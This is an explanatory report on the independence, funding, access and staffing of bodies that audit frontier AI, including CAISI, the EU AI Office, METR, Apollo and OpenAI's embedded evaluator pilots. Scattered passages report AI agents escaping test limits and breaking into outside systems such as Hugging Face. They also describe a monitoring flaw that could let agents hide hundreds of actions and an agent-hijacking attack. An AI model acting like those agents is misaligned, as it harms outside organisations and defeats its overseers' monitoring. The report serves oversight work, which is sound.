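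Forty evaluations is a lot for such a small body, but the number doesn't measure how thorough they were, how many faults they found or whether any developer changed a model as a result. Hatheway doubts that the centre is independent of the industry, because access is voluntary and the centre calls itself the industry's contact point. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the centre's published work includes assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that it has revealed little about its methods. A critical report on a Chinese model does an American administration no harm, so these assessments are weak evidence of the centre's willingness to offend.

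Political control became more visible in 2026. Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April and left within days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which draws on earlier reporting, the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In Hanretty and Koop's data, a typical Western European regulator changed its head about once every five years.

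Burns's removal also reduced the centre's capacity. Few people have worked on frontier models and want a government job, and nearly all of them come from a handful of companies. A body that tests those companies has reason to be somewhat cautious about hiring their former employees. But if an administration rules out people from whichever company it is in a dispute with, the centre will have trouble hiring the experts it needs, whatever its budget.

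By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and members of Congress were asking why. In October the news website The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

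The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gave a similar account on 8 November, based on two anonymous former officials. By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the president's preferred term for AI. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Nascimento made a similar suggestion about election authorities with ties to the government. The idea is not unreasonable, because distance from the president had not helped the centre much. In July the White House had left the centre out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws.

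Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The centre might also have stopped publishing because it had lost staff and had no permanent director, or because more of its work had become secret. A shortage of money alone does not convincingly explain why it stopped, because its budget was also small when it was publishing.

The American centre's budget is only about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre also works under a more interventionist government, which wants its own country's companies to win the AI race. Because the two bodies differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

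Some members of Congress want to establish the centre in law. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), one bill would create a centre within NIST, extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts until 2035 and require outside audits, but most testing would remain voluntary. Such a law would make it harder for a secretary to abolish the centre or rewrite its mission. It would have protected Burns only if it also limited the grounds for dismissing the director, and the centre could still have stopped publishing reports unless the law required them.

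### What the EU's AI Act guarantees

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, divides enforcement among several authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities handle most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

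Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for data protection authorities because it does not ban instructions from ministers or require a fixed term for the head or a separate budget. A government can therefore give this role to a department of a ministry.

The article's requirements on capacity are stricter. Member states must provide adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanent employees with a deep understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. They must review these needs every year and report to the Commission on resources every two years. These requirements alone do not guarantee adequate resources. Data protection law contains a similar duty, and five years after it took effect, most data protection authorities still reported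 too few staff.

Recent amendments gave the national authorities more time by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, which will probably be most of their work, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The states' next reports on resources, due in August 2027, should show which authorities are short of staff a few months before most of this work begins, but that leaves little time to recruit machine-learning engineers on civil service salaries.

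The AI Office has no independence of its own. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, and the Act defines it as a function of the Commission. EU treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from national governments, and this protects the Office well from a prime minister who wants to spare a local company. It has no comparable protection from the Commission's leaders, who also negotiate over trade and want more investment in AI. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. That threat will make the next decision about an American developer harder, and the AI Office's experts will not make that decision.

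On the other hand, the Office can draw on the Commission's powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code where necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

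Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint experts, who must be independent of AI developers, to evaluate a model on its behalf. They can come from a scientific panel that has the right to warn the Office about dangerous models. In principle, this gives the Office more expertise and some distance from the Commission's politics. But the Commission chooses the experts and decides what to do with their results. It also has to find people who can test frontier models but have no ties to the companies that make them.

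### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Checking whether a summary has been published takes little technical skill, so it suits an office with few technical staff.

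The safety questions are harder to check. Several developers had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their limits during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and noted that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

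The Commission was still gathering information at that point, and it is too early to judge the Office by its results. Four months is a short time for any regulator, and competition cases often take years. The requests may already have made developers more careful, but nobody outside the companies could easily tell.

Requests for information have a weakness that more time won't fix. The company describes its own conduct, and a regulator that can't test the description has to trust it, much as the FAA trusted Boeing about MCAS. The threat of a fine for false answers helps only if the company thinks someone might find out. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations and several researchers asked EU leaders to fund the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results.

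In September the Commission said that it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For now, the British institute has far more experience of testing these models than the AI Office does, but only the AI Office can legally require access to them.

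## Private and non-profit auditors of frontier AI

Like the British institute, private evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Ministers have little control over them, so their independence from the companies they examine matters most. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The agreements OpenAI signed in November give evaluators better access than most had before, but OpenAI still decides much of what they can see and publish.

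### Ties between evaluators and developers

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that people use "third-party audit" for different arrangements. A consultant hired by the company may count as a third party, even though the payment gives the consultant a reason to please the company. They cite the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, as an example of how a company can distort a consultant's work by controlling its publication.

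OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline payment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment never depends on the results. But like the accountants DeAngelo described, an assessor may fear losing the next contract if its report is unfavorable.

An evaluator that takes no money can still worry about losing access to developers' models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new audit laws, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but a group that specialises in unreleased models has little to study once developers shut it out, so access can influence it in much the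 same way as a fee.

Confidentiality terms limit what the public learns. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, any work based on them, and the contract's terms. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and listed several reports that assessors had published after such a review. But the excerpts did not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

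Shares and career plans can also tie evaluators to developers. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs at short notice. An evaluator may hope to work for a developer one day. Developers worry about such moves too, because someone who has worked inside one company could take its secrets to a rival.

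### Proposed remedies

Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and compared them on five features:

- how someone chooses the target and scope of the audit
- the auditor's independence, including who selects and pays it and whether auditors rotate
- the auditor's privileges, such as access and protection from retaliation
- professional standards, such as accreditation
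- what has to happen after the audit, such as publishing the results

Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, but outside examiners of AI products had struggled to get access. Raji and colleagues wanted a wider range of outsiders to take part, partly because they thought regulators lacked the capacity to do these audits themselves.

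Brundage and colleagues propose more specific rules. A lead auditor should not directly own shares in the audited company, but other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. People who move between an auditor and a company it audits should observe a cooling-off period. If the cooling-off period would exclude too many of the few qualified people, a recent employee of an AI company could do a narrow technical part of the audit as a subcontractor.

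That exception is practical but risky, because the narrow technical part may require the most important judgements, and a lead auditor with less expertise would have trouble questioning those judgements. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

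Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue. Other industries often limit each client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher for AI auditors because so few companies build frontier models. A firm that also had other kinds of clients could meet the usual limits more easily.

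A revenue limit does little to keep non-profits independent. An evaluator that charges nothing meets any such limit, yet losing access to one large developer could hurt it more than losing a tenth of its income would hurt an accounting firm. A forum proposal, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder, which addresses another weakness of non-profits.

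Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines particular systems. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader examination of how the company manages risk. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

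The levels stop a company from presenting a few days of testing as a full audit. But they mainly describe access and scope, so readers still need to know who chose and paid the auditor.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers some of this. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also calls for clear agreements on access. Disclosure is useful, but it doesn't show readers whether an evaluator's dependence on its client changed the report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to replace direct payment by the audited company, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could all gain from more demand for audits, but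 this recommendation is not obviously in an auditor's financial interest.

### How evaluators are funded

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, has grown quickly. According to CNBC (2026), it announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years. Still, $71 million is more than six times the American government centre's yearly budget, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

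METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it free access to their models. It also told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for reviewing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who control them, used to operate under a non-profit sponsor. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. One reason it gave was that a non-profit would struggle to meet growing demand for its evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y financed a separate team that builds tools to monitor AI agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's research and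 its governance work.

The new structure should give Apollo more staff and equipment, but it also adds a conflict of interest. Its product team is focusing on companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents, so Apollo may want to sell software to a developer its researchers are examining. Accounting rules restrict what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit for this reason. Apollo has reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. These directors could help limit the conflict, but boards rarely review the wording of individual findings.

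Vals AI is a commercial evaluator that builds tests of how well models do work in particular industries. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect it to earn revenue. If most of that revenue came from companies that buy AI, Vals AI would have less reason to please developers than an evaluator that depends on developers' fees.

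Faculty, another commercial firm, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's staff to test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fee would fall well below a 10% limit, but Accenture presumably wants other business that depends on good relations with AI companies. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation and said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

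METR can pay its staff from donations instead of developers' fees, but donors cannot give it the right to enter a company or publish what it finds there.

### The first embedded evaluations

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

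On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day and spoke of employee-like access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for evidence of bad management.

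By then OpenAI had tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The researchers used OpenAI's devices on its premises and had access to code, documents and some technical staff.

METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security limits. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

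Two people with good access found serious faults in three weeks, which suggests that access can matter more than team size. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal that it had.

In the Hugging Face review, METR was independent enough of OpenAI to refuse payment, but the investigators had too little time to read all the evidence themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days on site and eventually six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong,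 overconfident or missing important details.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must approve the employees they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
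| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that its client might buy has a larger financial tie to that client than a fee would create. Goodfire's refusal is evidence that it values its independence, though a future offer could tempt its shareholders.

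Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI pays for computing power and provides equipment and desks, but Transluce and its staff take no other payment. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also report its working conditions under AEF-1.

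OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the public report. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's managers cannot resolve. A committee with authority over OpenAI will therefore see every finding, but outsiders will have to trust it to act on them.

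Apollo has similar terms with OpenAI, which may redact confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

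These rights are a clear improvement on the summer pilot. Readers who know that a company removed evidence can give the report less weight, rather than risk assuming that the auditor found no problems.

The access is still well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says it is not comparable to an employee's. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expected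 to deepen these relationships.

Mother Jones considers OpenAI's control over staff and scope incompatible with an independent investigation. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the published terms support much of its description. Its objection to staff approval seems too strong, since any company would want to screen visitors who handle unreleased models. A list of permitted interviewees is a bigger problem, because the employee who knows about a hidden fault may not be on it.

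The four studies also leave a large gap because, as thezvi notes, none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such company-wide examination is a large part of what Brundage and colleagues mean by a Level 2 audit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while negotiating these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had been closely involved in the Hugging Face review by METR and Redwood.

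OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

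The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety and gave other reasons as a pretext. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

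Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. The company has not published its evidence, perhaps for legal reasons, and the researchers have an interest in how others see their conduct. Either way, the episode could weaken outside evaluation. An evaluator with a few weeks on site relies on employees to explain where to look, and employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with evaluators will probably be more careful. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, with protection for those who follow them, would help in both cases.

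### What the laws require

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ the evaluators. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

The registry will make it easier to find out who works as an AI auditor, but registration alone doesn't make an auditor skilled or independent. The laws also left open whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to embed evaluators, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Newsom asked a group of experts to make recommendations on both questions in a report due in November.

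According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, endorsed the bill.

Since the developer commissions the audit, it presumably also chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. The law still makes an important difference, because a developer that drops an auditor it dislikes must hire another. Switching auditors gains the developer little if every available auditor is strict, but if one is lenient, that auditor may get most of the work.

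The requirement could also create more work than qualified people can do. Auditors need experts in fields as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health, according to guidelines that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, helped to write. He told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. A voluntary system has a larger problem, however, because the companies with the most to hide can refuse to take part.

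The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary, though President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but keeps each company responsible for developing its technology safely. According to CNBC, it remained unsettled who should fund evaluators, what access they should have and how they should report. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, which shows how much freedom companies have to decide what such an evaluation includes.

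### Licensed auditors and the credit rating agencies

Fathom, an American policy non-profit, wants the government to license private verification organisations. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government would set standards for safe outcomes, and these organisations would check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would need a certificate from a licensed organisation and would gain partial protection from some kinds of legal liability. An organisation could lose its licence if it failed to ensure that its clients met the standards.

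Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks this would separate the technical question of whether a model is safe from the political question of what the government should force companies to do. Competing organisations could also develop better tests faster than a government department. Freedman agrees that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue may start approving everything, but sees government oversight as the remedy. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes such organisations and that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

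Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, objects that this resembles the system that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies also had government approval, but an honest rating could lose them a client immediately. Any penalty for a bad rating came years later and was too small to threaten their survival.

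Scholl also uses accounting as an example. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of only $745,000. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, did lose its clients, but Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If only a handful of AI auditors were qualified, a government might be just as reluctant to revoke one's licence, and the shortage would then weaken the rules on independence.

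The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to deter an auditor from leniency. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lenient certificate keeps a client worth $2 million a year in profit, and that losing the licence would cost the auditor $50 million. If leniency carries a 1% chance per year of losing the licence, its expected cost is $500,000 a year, and the auditor gains by being lenient. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $5 million, and the auditor does better by being honest. Deterrence depends less on the size of the penalty than on how likely someone is to discover a bad certificate while the auditor still has something to lose.

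Scholl also considers assigning auditors at random, one of the reforms discussed for rating agencies. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but he argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's auditors innovate.

A government could get private auditors to compete to satisfy it instead of the developer by rewarding accuracy. In Gujarat, the reformed system assigned auditors at random and later paid the more accurate ones more. A licensing authority could similarly have a public testing institute repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, then give higher fees or more work to the auditors who missed least. The repeat tests would also raise the chance of discovering a bad certificate. The authority would need skilled staff of its own, so the government would still have to pay for some of the expertise that private auditing is meant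 to supply.

Scholl's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that some buyers of AI may prefer a quick, cheap certificate because other people could bear much of the harm from a failure. A person who buys a building, by contrast, usually wants a strict fire inspection because they suffer if it burns down.

Insurers could create some of the missing demand for strict audits. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage suggests that they could make an independent evaluation a condition of cover. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. An insurer that chose and paid the auditor would want to know about faults, since it would pay for the damage. But it would care much less about losses above its policy limit, and the worst accidents that frontier auditors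 hope to prevent could cost far more than any insurer would cover.

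## Whether the findings carry over to frontier AI auditors

Most of the evidence about auditors comes from fields with hundreds of factories, banks or elections to examine, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein and colleagues made the most direct attempt to apply other industries' experience to AI. They asked which audits a government should do itself and how many people it would need.

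### Lessons from nine industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover company accounts, credit ratings of securities, civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. Stein and colleagues call an audit critical if the product could badly harm outsiders, its risks are uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to verify, and the information involved is sensitive. Public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were critical and a few firms dominated the market.

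They turned this pattern into three steps. A government first asks how critical an audit is, because a critical one needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. It then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. Private firms have an advantage if there are many audits and little of the information is sensitive. Finally, the government chooses the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

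For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit an AI company's governance and most of its security, and run standard sets of questions using the same access as any user.

Stein and colleagues recorded who does the audits in each industry, not how well the audits work, which weakens this reasoning. They rank aviation near the top for public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. They also treat public bodies as likely to be independent because the audited company neither chooses nor pays them. They mention politicisation as an exception, but the American testing centre's troubles in 2026 suggest it is a rather important one.

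### Estimates of staff and cost

Stein and colleagues estimated how many AI auditors a country like the United States needs. They divided each public body's auditing staff by its industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for American revenue from generative AI in 2024. Aviation had 1,822 auditing staff and $63 billion in revenue, or about 29 people per billion dollars, which gives about 720 AI auditors.

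| Regime | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting, securities ratings, radio devices | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

The nuclear figure is much too high because its denominator is the $0.36 billion that American nuclear plants are estimated to spend on cybersecurity, rather than the industry's revenue. The equivalent for AI would be what developers spend on security, which is far less than their revenue. The division also looks wrong, since 36 staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion, not the 66.67 printed in the appendix. The power grid estimate has the same problem with its denominator. Aviation and medical devices are fairer comparisons because they use sales of the product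 itself, and they still imply between 100 and 900 people. But revenue is a crude guide to an auditor's workload, because a developer can double its sales without releasing twice as many models.

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts how much work it would take to audit one model. If AI risks turn out to be high, four kinds of testing would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks on the model by specialists, tests that give it extra tools, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects on society. Together they would take 40 to 400 person-months.

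If auditing one model takes 40 to 400 person-months, the British institute's 100 technical staff, who can supply 1,200 person-months a year, could audit between three and 30 models a year. The 38 people in the EU AI Office's safety team could audit between one and 11, and an American centre with 30 to 40 people could audit between one and about ten. All three bodies have other work, so the real numbers would be lower.

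The study gives no costs in money. If an American technical employee costs $350,000 a year, as the think tank IFP estimates, the staff needed to test one model would cost between $1.2 million and $11.7 million. The upper figure is slightly more than the American centre's budget. Public bodies are therefore probably too small to test every frontier model thoroughly, but these figures can't show whether another million dollars would do more good than a better statute.

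### Few developers

Stein and colleagues assume that the AI market has six firms, two with a quarter of the revenue each and four with an eighth each. An auditor that worked for all six, and charged fees in proportion to their revenue, would get 25% of its income from each of the two largest clients and 12.5% from each of the others. Every client would therefore exceed a 10% limit on the share of income from any one client, even though the auditor served the whole market.

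Non-profits are in a similar position. METR's 2026 risk assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If METR fell out with one of them, it would lose a quarter of the companies in the study.

A small market also weakens random assignment, which helped in Gujarat. If a regulator randomly picks one of four qualified auditors for each developer every year, a developer has a one in four chance of getting the same auditor again, compared with one in 40 if there were 40 auditors. Auditors who expect to get the same client again soon have more reason to please it, so it matters more that someone other than the client pays them.

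Independence from government also matters more when there are few developers, because ministers may see each one as essential to national security or growth. In this respect, frontier AI is more like the competition cases involving national champions than ordinary securities regulation.

Staff and budget go further when there are few developers to audit. A public body can hope to examine all six developers, whereas it could never examine every radio device on sale. The small number of developers therefore mainly makes independence more valuable.

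### Access that the developer controls

A factory inspector can usually find the chimney. An AI auditor may not even know that a model exists until its developer mentions it.

Good access can make a small team productive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The centre's team had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and it later found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. The team combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using. This is the audited company's own account of a successful collaboration, so it probably isn't typical. Still, it shows what a skilled team can do with good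 access, which the centre had only because OpenAI agreed to it.

Extra staff can't make up for poor access. Suppose an auditor can see the systems that contain 40% of a developer's serious faults and finds half of those faults, or 20% of the total. Better staff who found three quarters of the visible faults would raise the share found to 30%. Giving the original staff access to systems that contain 80% of the faults would raise it to 40%. Without more access, even perfect testers could not find more than 40%.

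Legal protection from dismissal doesn't give auditors access either. Mother Jones reports that in October 2026 METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI's November agreement instead covers one large training run, though METR may set its own priorities within that run. According to thezvi, Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Sam Altman had promised them employee-like access.

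An evaluator may rely on a developer for both the model and some of the computing power needed to test it. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and METR uses free credits from the companies it evaluates.

Independence and capacity help an auditor less while the developer controls access. A statute or a binding contract can give the auditor a right of access, but the usual indices of formal independence barely measure this right. Once access is secure, both independence and capacity become more useful, because the auditor has more to examine and the developer can no longer punish an unwelcome report by shutting the auditor out.

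### Scarce and expensive specialists

About 2,000 people in the world can build the large models that other AI products depend on, according to an estimate in Jacobs's July 2025 article, *In Silicon Valley's AI war, top researchers now command multi-million dollar paychecks*. The article cites Financial Times figures that put senior AI research scientists' pay at $3 million to $7 million a year, about 50% more than in 2022. Mid-level engineers at large technology companies got $500,000 to $2 million.

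Not every auditor needs to be able to build a frontier model, so audit bodies can recruit from a larger group. But developers want many of the same people. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* (March 2026), a technology executive lists AI safety researchers among the three most aggressively recruited groups. He also found that jobs that once took two or three months to fill were taking four to six or more.

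METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000 in 2026. That is competitive with the lower end of mid-level industry pay, but only a sixth to a fourteenth of what senior researchers can earn. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was short of talent rather than money. Donors have since committed roughly $71 million, enough to pay METR's 35 or so employees the advertised maximum for about four years. Another large donation would probably not produce many more evaluators soon.

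Public bodies can offer less than industry. The Stack reports that the first job advertisements for Britain's AI Security Institute offered £85,000 to £135,000. That was far more than the average London civil servant's salary of about £39,000, but far below industry pay. The institute now adds a "technical talent allowance" to its technical staff's base salaries.

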